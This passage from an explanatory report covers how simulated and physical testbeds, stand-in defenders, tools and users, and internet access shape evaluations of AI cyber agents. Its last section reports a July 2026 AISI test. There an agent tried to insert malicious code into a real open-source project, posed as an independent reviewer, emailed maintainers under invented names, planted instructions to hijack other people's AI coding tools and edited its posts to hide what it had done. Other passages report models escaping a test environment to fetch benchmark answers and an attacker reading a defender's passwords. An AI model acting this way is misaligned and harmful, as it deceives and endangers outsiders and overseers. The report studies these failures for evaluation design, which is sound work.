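| NIST chemical section | Controller, switches, firewall | Reaction, sensors, control decisions | One equipment rack | How network delays and security devices affect control | Damage to a physical reactor |
| SWaT | Water, sensors, pumps, controllers, network | Nothing major, but the plant is scaled down | 19 litres a minute | How an attack spreads through a physical process | Effects in a city-sized plant |
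| Cyber Yankee | Office software; a waterworks every third year | Office workers, industrial devices | About 1,500 virtual machines | Whether attackers can reach industrial devices across a defended network | Physical effects, in years without the waterworks |

The right choice for evaluating AI agents depends partly on how far the agents get. If every agent gets stuck in the office network, as Claude Mythos Preview did in AISI's first Cooling Tower results, a real pump at the far end adds cost without providing any information. Once agents regularly reach the controllers, the accuracy of the lower layers affects the score.

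### How builders argue for fidelity

For eleven of the testbeds in the 2015 survey, the builders gave some argument for fidelity. Seven relied on real systems, through measurements from a working plant or just conversations with people who ran one. One of these seven teams cited "discussions with some industry partners" and its own experience. The other four teams followed published standards. Such arguments help to show that a testbed contains the right components, but they are weak evidence that the finished testbed behaves correctly.

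Only two teams gave measurements that others could try to reproduce. At Mississippi State University, Reaves and Morris described 11 properties of Modbus traffic, including packet size, error count and the time between messages. They also attacked their simulated devices and real ones and compared the results. According to Holm and colleagues, Reaves and Morris took the 11 properties from the rules of intrusion detection systems, so the measurements suit research on those systems. They are weaker evidence for agent tests, because an agent could send a command that ordinary traffic never contains and get a reply that no real device would give.

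The second team, Siaterlis and Genge at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, measured whether their testbed could compute seven physical processes quickly enough. It was fast enough for six. The seventh, a standard model of a large power grid, needed a result every 24 milliseconds, but the testbed took 155. Publishing this failure is useful because it helps other researchers know which experiments to avoid.

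Comparing a copy directly with its original gives better evidence of realism than citing standards. *Virtualization of Industrial Control System Testbeds for Cybersecurity* compares a virtual testbed with a physical one, because researchers draw all their conclusions from the testbed and so need to validate it. In 2015, Holm and colleagues found no accepted measure for such comparisons. *ICS-CTM2* (2022) proposed a maturity model for grading testbeds, but even a high grade would not make SWaT, a water treatment testbed, suitable for studying a power grid.

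### The Aurora generator test

In March 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a 27-ton diesel generator to show that a cyberattack could destroy heavy machinery. A generator connected to the grid has to turn in step with it. If a circuit breaker disconnects the generator and reconnects it after it has drifted out of step, the grid wrenches it back into step. Engineers already knew that such accidents caused damage, and the laboratory had damaged a small motor this way in 2006. According to Control Global's *18 years later* (2025), the laboratory staged the larger test because earlier hacking demonstrations had failed to get decision-makers' attention. The test damaged 14 of the engine's 16 cylinders and destroyed the coupling between engine and generator.

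Waltman's *Aurora* reports that the project cost more than $2 million and took almost a year to plan, for one three-minute test. It also needed an unusual site. Idaho National Laboratory says its location and size allow it to study threats at the scale of a power grid in a "safe and isolated configuration".

The best argument for using real equipment here concerns the protective relays, which detect electrical faults and open circuit breakers to limit damage. Power Magazine's *What You Need to Know (and Don’t) About the AURORA Vulnerability* states that relay experts planned the test to reflect real conditions and left the protective equipment switched on. Joe Weiss, a co-author of the article who worked on countermeasures to Aurora, wrote in Control Global's *Not all cyberattacks are malware incidents* (2020) that the damage occurred before the existing relays could act. A simulation that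 assumed the relays would respond in time would have shown the generator surviving.

A model could have shown the same damage only if it included several things that a simple power grid simulation leaves out. *Mitigation of the AURORA Threat Through Protection and Control Engineering Practice* (2011), from EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, explains that to calculate the torque, or twisting force, on the shaft, engineers need to know the brief surge of current after reconnection and how strongly the rest of the grid drives it. They can leave out the governor, which regulates the engine's power, because it takes seconds to respond and the violent part is over before then.

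Predicting what will break requires more than knowing the torque. The engine, coupling and generator twist against each other, so the model has to treat them as separate masses. *Modeling Components of a Turbine-Generator System for Sub-Synchronous Oscillation Studies with Modelica* describes such a shaft model, joined to an electrical model of the generator. Damage also depends on the shaft's history, because every past fault and rough connection has used up some of its life. EPRI therefore says that the question of how much torque causes what damage "cannot be answered easily". Predicting 14 ruined cylinders would also have required the relays' true delays and a mechanical model of the diesel engine.

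The test showed what an attacker with access to the equipment could do, but not how hard that access is to get, because the engineers had it from the start. Experts disagree about the practical risk. Weiss considers it serious, and he quotes and disputes a 2019 report by the security company Dragos that called it extremely difficult or even impossible to produce an Aurora-like effect by manipulating equipment directly. An AI agent that took over an emulated relay in a cyber range would provide evidence about how hard access is to get. Evaluators could combine that evidence with what engineers already know about generators, so they would not need to destroy a generator for every agent they test.

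Destructive tests can also improve computer models. *Lessons Learned from Generator Destructive Testing* (2019) describes how engineers deliberately caused electrical faults in a hydroelectric generator before its coils were replaced. They recorded the voltages and currents during each fault, partly so that others could validate computer models of generators against the measurements. Engineers can then use those models to study many faults that they would not want to cause in real equipment.

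### Shortcuts that change the result

Whether a timing error matters depends on the process. In the pump example, the water rises by a millimetre a second, so a delay of 155 milliseconds lets it rise about 0.16 millimetres too far, which is negligible. The same delay made the Joint Research Centre's grid model more than six times too slow. NIST's chemical model advances in steps of 1.8 seconds, which is fine for a factory where a disturbance can take hours to have a noticeable effect, but too long for a generator, which could break within a single step.

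Slow processes complicate tests of agents. An agent that changes a setting and sees no effect for ten minutes may conclude that its attack has failed and undo a change that would have worked. If the evaluators stop recording when the agent stops issuing commands, they may miss damage that develops later. Candell and colleagues expected the slow chemistry to delay their penetration tests, in which researchers attack the system themselves, and wanted a process that reacts within seconds. Speeding up the simulated chemistry would shorten the wait, but it would give the plant's operators less time to notice an attack than they would have in a real plant.

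Builders can test whether simplified timing affects the results. NIST planned to add artificial delay, irregularity and errors to the network traffic and measure how the process performed as each increased. Evaluators need to know the exact delay in a real plant if an agent's success rate changes sharply between delays of 5 and 50 milliseconds, but not if it stays the same.

Gaps in protocol coverage are harder to spot. Holm and colleagues cite an industry estimate that 150 to 200 protocols exist for supervising industrial equipment. They found only about 15 mentioned across the testbeds they surveyed, most often Modbus and DNP3, and no discussion of protocols for nine of the testbeds. A builder who inspects a real plant with standard tools may not learn what is missing. When Hahn and Govindarasu inspected a control system at Iowa State University, a popular network scanner failed to identify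 53 of the 157 open ports, the numbered channels on which devices accept messages.

An imitation device may also handle a protocol's common messages correctly but the rest badly. It might reject an unusual command that a real controller would accept, blocking an attack that would have worked. Or it might answer a scan that would crash a real controller. An agent that scans everything could then look stealthy in the test, even though in a real plant it would cause an outage and alert the operators within minutes. Real or properly emulated controllers avoid this problem.

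Missing physical feedback can mislead both the agent and the scorer. Suppose an agent orders a pump to stop and the imitation controller replies that it has stopped. If no model connects the pump to the tank, the water level stays at 2.5 metres, and the agent may conclude that its command failed or that the plant is fake. A scorer that checks only the controller's reply would record a successful attack on the water supply, even though the agent has shown only that it can get a command accepted. A few lines of arithmetic to update the water level would fix this, at far less cost than a real tank. Evaluators who want to claim that the attack would damage the pump would need much more, as Aurora shows.

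Leaving safety systems out of a simulation generally makes the agent look more dangerous than it is. Many tanks have a float switch that cuts power to the pump when the water reaches a certain height, regardless of the controller's commands. If the simulation lacks one, an agent can flood the building by changing a single number. The Tennessee Eastman model includes a safety limit that shuts the process down when the reactor's pressure exceeds 3,000 kilopascals. The shutdown prevents an explosion but still stops production, so a test that counts only explosions would miss that harm. Simulating a safety system that always works instantly can make the agent look less dangerous than it is. The generator in Idaho, for example, broke despite having its usual protection.

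### The case for cheap models

Real equipment makes an agent's failures easier to believe, but it limits how often anyone can run the test. Green, Le and colleagues, who built the Lancaster testbed, call development "costly, labour- and time-intensive", and *ICS-CTM2* adds that it requires specialists from several disciplines. Each run then takes as long as the physical process. The tank in the pump example takes about 17 minutes to fill, so a thousand runs on one real tank would take more than 11 days without a break, even if emptying it took no time. A hundred software copies running in parallel would finish the same thousand runs in under three hours.

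Because agents vary from run to run, evaluators may learn less about a rare behaviour from a dozen attempts on a perfect replica than from thousands on a rough copy, as long as the copy includes whatever provokes the behaviour. Software can also be reset to exactly the same starting state. A real plant's filters clog and its valves wear, so agents tested at different times may face slightly different conditions. NIST published the code of its chemical model, so other laboratories can start from the same simulated factory, which is not possible with a physical plant such as SWaT.

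Simulation also removes the risk of physical injury, so operators are under less pressure to interrupt a test. In a real plant, they have to stop an agent before it ruptures a pipe, so they cannot know whether it would have continued. In a simulated plant, they can let the pipe burst and watch what the agent does next.

These advantages explain why NIST started with a mathematical simulation to predict how network problems would affect the process, before adding real equipment to study how a practical system behaved. Evaluators of agents could similarly use a cheap copy for the thousands of runs needed to estimate how often something happens, then repeat a few of the resulting attacks on real controllers. An attack that works on the copy but fails on the hardware reveals an error in the copy. Attacks that fail on the copy but would work on the hardware are harder to catch, because nobody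 has a reason to try them on the hardware. So in some of the hardware runs, the agent should choose its own attack from scratch.

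## Using stand-ins for defenders, users, tools and websites

An agent's surroundings can include more than pumps and controllers. An office also has security staff, customers, online services and years of clutter. Evaluators rarely include the real ones and instead use stand-ins, which are cheaper substitutes. A language model might play the customer, or a short program might respond to requests in place of a payment service.

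Stand-ins make tests safer as well as cheaper. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a system that generates safety tests for agents, simulates every tool, so an agent that makes a destructive choice contacts no real service and changes no real system. But a stand-in can change a test's result, and in 2026 several teams measured by how much.

### Defenders

Human defenders are too expensive to use for hundreds of runs, and AISI's best-known ranges have none. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) replaced the security team with AI agents that watch the logs, change passwords and block suspicious connections while another agent attacks. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a much smaller model from Alias Robotics, where most of the researchers work.

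The researchers used three tiers of test environment. The first was a set of commercial training labs that outsiders cannot modify, so the attacker faced no defender. The attacker captured 14 of 27 flags in a 15-machine lab. The second was MHBench, an open-source platform with networks of 2 to 30 machines and a limit of 60 minutes per session. The third was a pair of unpublished exercises from CYBER RANGES, a company that trains military and government teams. One imitates a technology company, the other a healthcare provider and a government agency.

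| Network | No defender | Weaker defence | Stronger defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHBench, 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 (one machine guarded) | 0 of 6 (all guarded) |
| MHBench, 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 (one machine guarded) | 0 of 30 (all guarded) |
| Company exercise | 11 of 13 machines in 4 hours | 11 of 13 in 5 hours (alias2-mini) | 6 of 13 in 12 hours (Opus 4.6) |
| Military exercise | Fully taken over in about 48 hours | 0 of 15 in 5 hours (alias2-mini) | 0 of 15 in 7 hours (Opus 4.6) |

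The paper's headline claim that defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0 and 55% leaves out the weaker defences. When defenders guarded one machine, the attacker still captured 60 to 70% of the flags on MHBench, and against alias2-mini it took 85% of the machines in the company exercise.

The defences on MHBench were also perfect partly because the networks had no users. In the 30-machine network, the defenders blocked incoming connections so thoroughly that every server became unreachable. A company that did this would shut down its own business, but nobody on MHBench was trying to use the servers. Some contests rule out this tactic, such as the attack-and-defence games in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025), where each agent has to keep its own services running while protecting them.

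The evidence from the professional exercises is weaker than it looks in the table, because there was only one run with each defender. In the company exercise, the attacker captured 11 machines without a defender and 6 with one, but an earlier undefended session had also ended at 6, partly because some workstations crashed. The longer time is better evidence that the Opus 4.6 defender helped, although the attacker still gained control of the company's user accounts. In the military exercise, the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to win without opposition, while the defended sessions lasted only 5 and 7 hours. In one undefended session of about 4 hours, the attacker captured only 3 machines. The alias2-mini defender also put its firewall rules on the wrong computer. The researchers mostly credit the strong passwords and login limits already in place.

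Some differences between an AI defender and a human team raise the score, and others lower it. In the professional exercises, the AI defender had a full plan of the network, every administrator password and a 30-minute head start. The attacker was also noisy, despite instructions to be stealthy, so Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues think their results probably overstate how well defenders detect intruders. However, the Opus 4.6 defender changed the company's passwords but left the default password on the monitoring system that had recorded the changes. Human teams make such mistakes too, but nobody has shown that they make them equally often.

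Adding a defender can also create a containment problem. In one run, the attacker and defender shared a computer, and the attacker read the defender's instructions, which contained administrator passwords for the whole range. The researchers then gave the two agents separate machines. Attackers that could not reach their targets also turned to the defender's machine and the platform hosting the range, until the researchers put both out of scope.

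Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that dynamic ranges will stay difficult as AI improves, because defenders will improve along with attackers. But the score then measures the gap between attacker and defender, so if it falls from one year to the next, the attacker may have become worse or the defender better. To track attackers over time, evaluators would have to keep the same defender, and better attackers might then start to beat it every time.

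Simpler defences are easier to hold constant. In their AgentCyberRange benchmark, Liu and colleagues used antivirus software and periodically restarted some machines, so that an intruder without a way back in would lose access. In selected networks, a model also played a security operator who reacted to repeated failed logins and noisy scans. When the antivirus software removed a malicious file, agents sometimes altered the file and regained access. The researchers did not run the same networks with the defences switched off, so it is unclear how much the defences reduced the agents' success.

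### Machines and networks

Many benchmarks replace complete machines with containers. A container gives a program its own files and network address, but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with every other container on the host. A virtual machine has its own kernel and needs more memory. AgentCyberRange ran all 156 of its machines as containers on one Linux server with 247 gigabytes of memory. The attacking and defending computers in the CYBER RANGES exercises were virtual machines with 8 gigabytes each. At that size, 156 virtual machines would need about 1,250 gigabytes, roughly five times the memory of the AgentCyberRange server.

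Containers are also quick to replace, so each run can start from a clean copy. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues ran all their practical exercises in containers for isolation and reproducibility, but admit they cannot guarantee that benchmark scores carry over to real security work.

Because the containers share a Linux kernel, such a range has no real Windows machines. Liu and colleagues say their benchmark does not cover attacks on Windows domains, which many companies use to manage their accounts and computers. Both CYBER RANGES exercises included such domains, and the attacker won by taking them over. The shared kernel also means that a range cannot give just one computer an outdated kernel, and that an agent attacking the kernel is attacking part of the barrier that contains it.

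Test networks are small as well. Those in AgentCyberRange have 15 to 23 machines, with three to six on the intended attack path. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues mention another team's test on a university network with 8,000 machines. Size probably matters, because agents in AgentCyberRange wasted many steps on machines without a usable weakness. On MHBench, Opus 4.6 captured every flag in the four small and medium networks where it did best, but only 8 of 25 and 20 of 30 in two larger ones. The 60-minute limit may explain part of that difference.

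Builders often enlarge a network by copying machines, which distorts the score in another way. The 30-machine MHBench network has ten web servers with the same flaw and ten employee computers with the same weak password. The attacker therefore captured its 20 flags by using one method for each type of machine and repeating it ten times. The copying also helps explain why guarding one web server achieved so little, since the attacker could use any of the other nine. In a real office, ten servers of different ages might have ten different weaknesses or none, and a single guarded machine could be the only way in.

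### Tools

Agents act through tools such as email, calendars and payment services. Connecting an untested agent to the real services is risky, and programming copies of them takes time. In 2023, Ruan and colleagues introduced ToolEmu, which avoided both problems by having the language model GPT-4 imitate the tools. When an agent orders a bank transfer, GPT-4 reads the tool's description and makes up the bank's reply, so no money moves.

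ToolEmu covered 311 tools with 144 test cases, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). An evaluation took about 15 minutes, compared with about 8 hours in a real sandbox. Human judges agreed that 68.8% of the failures it identified were real-world risks, so nearly a third were false alarms. This figure doesn't measure how many dangerous actions ToolEmu missed because GPT-4 never presented the agent with the situation that would have provoked them.

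A later study, *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026), helps explain why imitation goes wrong. The researchers gave seven language models everything needed to imitate a tool: the current records, the agent's request and the tool's program code. Each model had to predict the tool's reply and any changes to the records, and the researchers compared these predictions with the results of running the code.

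The models correctly left the records alone at least 97.5% of the time when a request should change nothing. When a request should change something, they got the records right in only 10 to 23% of cases, and in 3 to 12% of cases with five or more changes. For four of the models, more than half of the wrong predictions involving three or more changes came with a fully correct reply, so the reply did not reveal the error.

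Suppose an agent cancels an order. The simulated shop confirms the cancellation, but its records show no refund. The agent later checks, finds the refund missing and issues one itself. In a real shop, the customer would then have two refunds. An evaluator might record this as a serious mistake, even though the agent acted sensibly on the information it received.

The *EnvSimBench* figures somewhat exaggerate the practical problem. A prediction counted as wrong if a single entry differed, even a timestamp that no model could know without running the code. The models also answered without extended reasoning. But a small model trained for this task scored only 45.3% overall, against 42.3% for the best general-purpose model, so training alone brought little improvement.

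Letting a program keep the records, as *ForesightSafety-SAGE* does, is more reliable, but the program still has to match the real service. *MCP-Persona* (2026) describes coded copies of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, and compares them with 50 recorded interactions with the real tools. Half of the recorded interactions had failed, so the comparison also covered error handling. Imitations based only on the documentation returned generic error messages, whereas the real service gives specific codes. Studying how the real tools behaved roughly tripled the similarity of the responses. Accurate errors matter because an agent decides what to try next partly by reading them.

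A stand-in cannot be compared with the original tool if that tool never existed. *SynthTools* (2025) presents a method for inventing large numbers of tools and having a model simulate them. The developers inspected some responses by hand and used a second model to judge thousands more. These checks can show that the responses are consistent, but not that they match those of a real tool.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI combined imitation with pieces of the real environment to study how an unreleased model would behave as a coding agent for the company's own staff. Letting the model act on live systems could have caused the leaks and damage they were trying to predict. Instead, they had it continue from about 120,000 records of earlier sessions, with GPT-5.4 imitating the tools.

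To measure realism, the researchers showed another copy of GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation and asked it to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated version only 11.6% of the time. They then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code in which it could run many of the commands, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A different model or an experienced programmer might still have noticed differences that GPT-5.4 missed. Read-only access also means the simulator is no longer fully cut off from outside systems.

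Small mismatches with reality can greatly distort test results. In a related experiment with ordinary ChatGPT conversations, Williams and colleagues predicted how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for the answer. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the rate after release was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the test setup and the live product, rather than to changes in what people asked.

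### Users and websites

Evaluators testing a customer service agent usually have a language model play the customers. In τ-bench, a widely used example, the agent works for an online shop or an airline. The model playing the customer receives written instructions, such as which flight to book, and the agent's score depends mainly on whether the company's database ends up in the right state. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) observed that direct comparisons between simulated and human users were still scarce. Two studies have since given people the same instructions as the models.

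*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played the user, reaching 77.8% with the most helpful ones. People often wrote short messages and left out details, while the simulated users tended to supply everything at once and stay polite when the agent made a mistake. When GPT-4o played the user, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of those from people.

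A simulated customer could match the human success rate without being realistic. Four models trained to imitate people or play characters produced lower success rates than real people did, but Zhou and colleagues attributed this to the models struggling to follow complicated instructions. In a small trial, the researchers told one model how people behave. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point scale.

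The choice of model to play the customer also affects the results. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the same agent and changed only that model. The agent's success rate on the shop tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. If two agents were tested with different simulated customers, an evaluator comparing them could mistake a difference of that size for progress.

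Simulated customers can make a task too hard as well as too easy. Seshadri and colleagues selected 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, which they defined by how often an agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five runs, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three. Part of the improvement on the tasks it had always failed may be chance, since an agent can fail a task five times through bad luck and do better on the next attempt with any customer, real or simulated.

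An average can also hide differences between groups of users. Among the American participants, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A test with a single simulated customer cannot show this difference. Even the human figures are approximate, because the participants were playing a written role and had no flight or refund of their own at stake.

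In cyber ranges, missing users can make an attack harder. During the military exercise, the attacker sent 21 phishing emails, but there was nobody to open them. A model-played employee as cooperative as the τ-bench customers might fall for every message, which would make the attack too easy. Still, a simulated person is a much safer target than a real one. In AISI's 2026 incident, an agent pressured a volunteer who would not have been involved if a model had played the software maintainer.

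Websites are easier to copy than people when their software is freely available. Liu and colleagues ran web applications, including the publishing system WordPress and the online shop software PrestaShop, on their own server, so agents could look for real flaws without harming anyone's website. But an installed copy lacks a working site's visitors and its years of accounts, posts and orders.

A copy that reproduces only a site's main pages would probably overstate agents' abilities. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away. Liu and colleagues placed some artificial flaws deep inside the applications, where an agent had to log in and find the right function to reach them.

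### A flight booking, built cheaply and faithfully

Suppose evaluators want to measure how often an AI agent at an airline's service desk changes bookings correctly. They could have one language model play the customer and another imitate the booking system. It would be more realistic, but more expensive, to have a person play the customer and a program update a database of invented bookings. Published figures show roughly how much each substitution matters, though they come from different experiments.

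| Part of the test | Cheap version | More faithful version | Published measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Language model | Person with the same instructions | Agent succeeds up to 77.8% of the time with models, 63.6% with people (Zhou and colleagues) |
| Booking system | Language model | Program with a database | Models get the records right 8.5 to 17.5% of the time when three to six entries change (*EnvSimBench*) |
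| Judging success | Automatic check of the database | Customer's opinion | Customers consider 70.6% of the automatic failures successful (Zhou and colleagues) |

Where possible, evaluators should simulate a flight booking system with a conventional program rather than a model. Changing a flight might alter the itinerary, the fare, the payment and the transaction log. A model would usually get at least one of these wrong, so an automatic check of the final records would fail the agent for errors it had not made. A program would make the changes correctly every time, and once written it costs almost nothing to run.

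Choosing who plays the customer is harder. On 165 tasks, the success rates in the table correspond to about 128 successes with the most helpful simulated customers and 105 with people. The failure rate rises from 22% with those simulated customers to 36% with people, so an airline that relied on the simulated result would have about 64% more failures than it expected.

Using human customers may take less time than evaluators assume. Seshadri and colleagues expected participants to need 35 to 40 minutes for four shop tasks, so one pass through 165 tasks would take 24 to 28 hours of people's time. That is reasonable for a final check but not for every new version of an agent. It would also be unacceptable to expose people to an agent that might threaten or deceive them, however little time it took.

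Even with human customers, researchers still have to decide how to score the result. Zhou and colleagues found that customers rated a third of the conversations that passed the automatic database check as failures or only partial successes. Combined with the 70.6% in the table, this implies that the customers and the check disagreed on nearly half of the conversations. Some disagreement is reasonable, since an agent that correctly refuses a forbidden refund may leave the customer unhappy. An airline that cares about both its rules and its customers therefore needs both measurements.

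Tests are easier to repeat with programs than with people, but not always when the program is a language model. A simulated customer may phrase the same request differently in every run, and the developer may withdraw the model behind it. Seshadri and colleagues considered using one of the models from the original τ-bench study, but its developer had retired it in October 2025. A saved copy of the booking program and its database will still behave the same way in ten years.

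Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated customers for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with real people to check whether the agents' ranking holds. AI defenders need a similar check. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared them with no defender, but not with human security staff. An agent's low score in a dynamic range therefore doesn't show that a company's own staff would stop it.

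## Deciding whether the agent may reach the internet

The internet is the hardest part of an agent's surroundings to replace with a stand-in. Evaluators can install a copy of an online shop or have a model play its customers, but nobody can copy everything an attacker might search for, read or download during a long attack, so evaluators must decide whether to give the agent a real connection, none, or something in between. In July 2026 AISI gave its agents a real connection, and some of them used it against strangers.

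### What a connection adds

Human attackers use the internet to download tools, read manuals for products they have just encountered, and look up published flaws in the version they are attacking. AISI gave its agents access to the open internet because a capable human attacker would have it. Without a connection, an agent can use only what it learned in training and what the evaluators installed. Training data ends some time before a model's release, so the agent may have no information about a flaw published last week. It may also fail because it lacks a tool that a real attacker would download.

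How much blocking internet access lowers an agent's score depends on the task. For a single step of an attack, evaluators can provide most of what the agent needs by installing the standard attack tools beforehand. This works less well for a long attack on unfamiliar software, because evaluators cannot predict what the agent will need. It also works less well when searching for information is part of the skill they want to measure.

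### What a connection costs

Companies that hire people to break into their systems agree beforehand on what the testers may touch. Evaluators can give an agent that kind of permission for their own range, but not on behalf of outsiders, such as a volunteer who maintains free software or GitHub, the platform where many programmers publish and discuss code. People outside the range have not agreed to take part and usually don't know that a test is running. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions in AISI's tests broke its terms of service.

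Internet access can also make the result less meaningful, because the agent may look up the answer. Han, Mankikar and colleagues report in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025) that on about 3% of the questions in three well-known question sets, agents with web search found a copy of the test with its answers on Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share models and data. When the team blocked the platform, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. Security exercises have the same weakness, because players often publish their solutions after a competition.

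In July 2026, OpenAI's models left their test environment and gained access to Hugging Face's systems to obtain a benchmark's solution, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026). Those models first had to get past a barrier, but an agent with an open connection can look for a published solution without the skill to do that.

Blocking all searches would remove some of the realism that justified the internet connection. A real attacker would read about a known flaw in a product, but could not read a walkthrough of the exercise. Evaluators can block pages that contain solutions only if they know where those pages are. Unpublished ranges have no solutions online at first, but an agent with internet access can post hints for later agents, as one did during AISI's tests.

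A sealed test is likely to give a score that is too low. Evaluators can grant internet access to correct this, but the score may then be too high, so they have to check successful runs for anything that inflated it.

### How malware researchers handled the same choice

Many malicious programs turn a computer into a bot, which waits for orders from a criminal's server. If researchers cut the bot off from that server, it may sit idle and they learn very little. If they connect it, it may start sending spam or attacking other people's computers.

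Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues (2011) described a way to avoid this all-or-nothing choice with GQ, their "farm" of deliberately infected machines. Every connection out of the farm passes through a gateway, and a separate server decides whether the gateway should allow the connection, slow it down, block it, redirect it or alter its contents. For a spam bot, the researchers might let the program fetch its orders, since it would do nothing without them. When the bot then tries to send spam, GQ redirects the messages to an imitation mail server inside the farm, which accepts and stores them. The bot carries on as if the spam had gone out, but no one receives it.

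The researchers started each program under rules that allowed almost nothing. GQ sent all outgoing traffic to a machine that accepted any connection but gave no meaningful reply. They studied what the program was trying to do, allowed the narrowest piece of traffic that it seemed to need and that they believed was safe, and ran it again. They repeated this until the program showed the behaviour they wanted to study.

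Over six years of developing and running GQ, the team had problems with both redirected and permitted traffic. Some spam programs checked the greeting of the mail server they had contacted, so the imitation server had to fetch the real server's greeting and repeat it. Even a small permitted exchange can have unexpected effects on the outside world. The team let a spam program called Waledac hold a short exchange with a real mail server because the exchange looked harmless, but the program's greeting was distinctive, and the team's addresses ended up on a blacklist.

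Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues (2012) found that few researchers reported taking this much care. Of the 36 academic papers they examined for *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments*, all of which had relied on running malware, 71% described no safety precautions. They advise researchers to consider giving malware internet access, since it may behave differently without it, but to at least redirect spam and infection attempts and suppress attacks that flood other computers with traffic. They also recommend publishing the containment rules and explaining how these may have affected the results. Readers can then judge whether a program did nothing because it was harmless or because the rules stopped it.

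Wroclawski and colleagues proposed a two-constraint approach for DETER, in which the testbed's limits on an experiment depend on the limits the experimenter sets. If the experimenter sets none, the operators can't assume anything about what the experiment might do, so the testbed has to block everything. The testbed can safely allow more when the experiment is restricted in a known way. For example, an experimenter might alter a worm's code so that it can attack only a certain range of addresses. The operators then have to keep traffic to those addresses inside the testbed, but can leave other connections open for collecting data.

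AI agents differ from malware in ways that affect both approaches. The case for a connection is weaker for an agent, because it gets its instructions from the evaluators and can do a lot in a sealed range, whereas a bot may be useless without its controller. But rules are harder to write for an agent. Malware follows its code, so its past behavior is a fair guide to what it will try next. An agent can take a new route each time, so a rule based on the first ten runs may not cover the eleventh. Its acceptable and unacceptable requests may also go to the same website.

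### The AISI tests of July 2026

AISI began the evaluation on 25 July 2026 to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. It ran seven models on the two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. According to OpenAI, the agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. AISI gave them unrestricted internet access and switched off the cyber classifiers.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real software project on GitHub. They stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. Later that day AISI disabled all users' access to the models and briefed the authorities, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

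AISI reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes nine of those 10 runs to Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
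| All seven | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Most of the 17 actions by Mythos 5 came from one agent pursuing one plan. It searched the public internet for words connected with its task and found a software project that it seems to have mistaken for part of the exercise. It then tried to get malicious code into the project, apparently as a way into the range. Software developer Simon Willison, who reproduced the technical report's diagram of these events on his blog, describes a 34.5-hour timeline. During that time, the agent used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and endorse its own code. It emailed both project maintainers under invented names. It also planted instructions meant to trick other people's AI coding tools into running harmful code.

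People outside the test stopped the attack. A member of the public became suspicious, opened the code in an isolated environment and warned others, and a maintainer refused the change. The agent briefly had access to the isolated environment. When challenged in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

GPT-5.6 Sol took two less dramatic actions. First, it opened accounts with outside services and used a GitHub credential that another developer's agent had left in public. Second, it made a server inside its test environment reachable from the internet and put attack code on it. OpenAI says the setup did not work and that there is no evidence that any outside system contacted the server. AISI considered neither action necessary for the task. The second action shows that an outbound connection can let outsiders in, which evaluators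 may overlook if they think of internet access only as a way to download tools.

No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But it reported that some actions had limited effects in contained circumstances, and that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI regarded the Mythos 5 sequence as its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being told to.

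The rates in the table differ greatly between models. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 21% of the runs with Mythos 5, 3% of those with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the runs with the other models. These percentages are rough, because some agents used what earlier ones had left online, and 44 runs without an incident are compatible with an underlying rate of nearly 7%. Still, testing only the other five models before approving internet access would have given evaluators a poor idea of what to expect from Mythos 5.

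### Why AISI had accepted the risk, and what it changed

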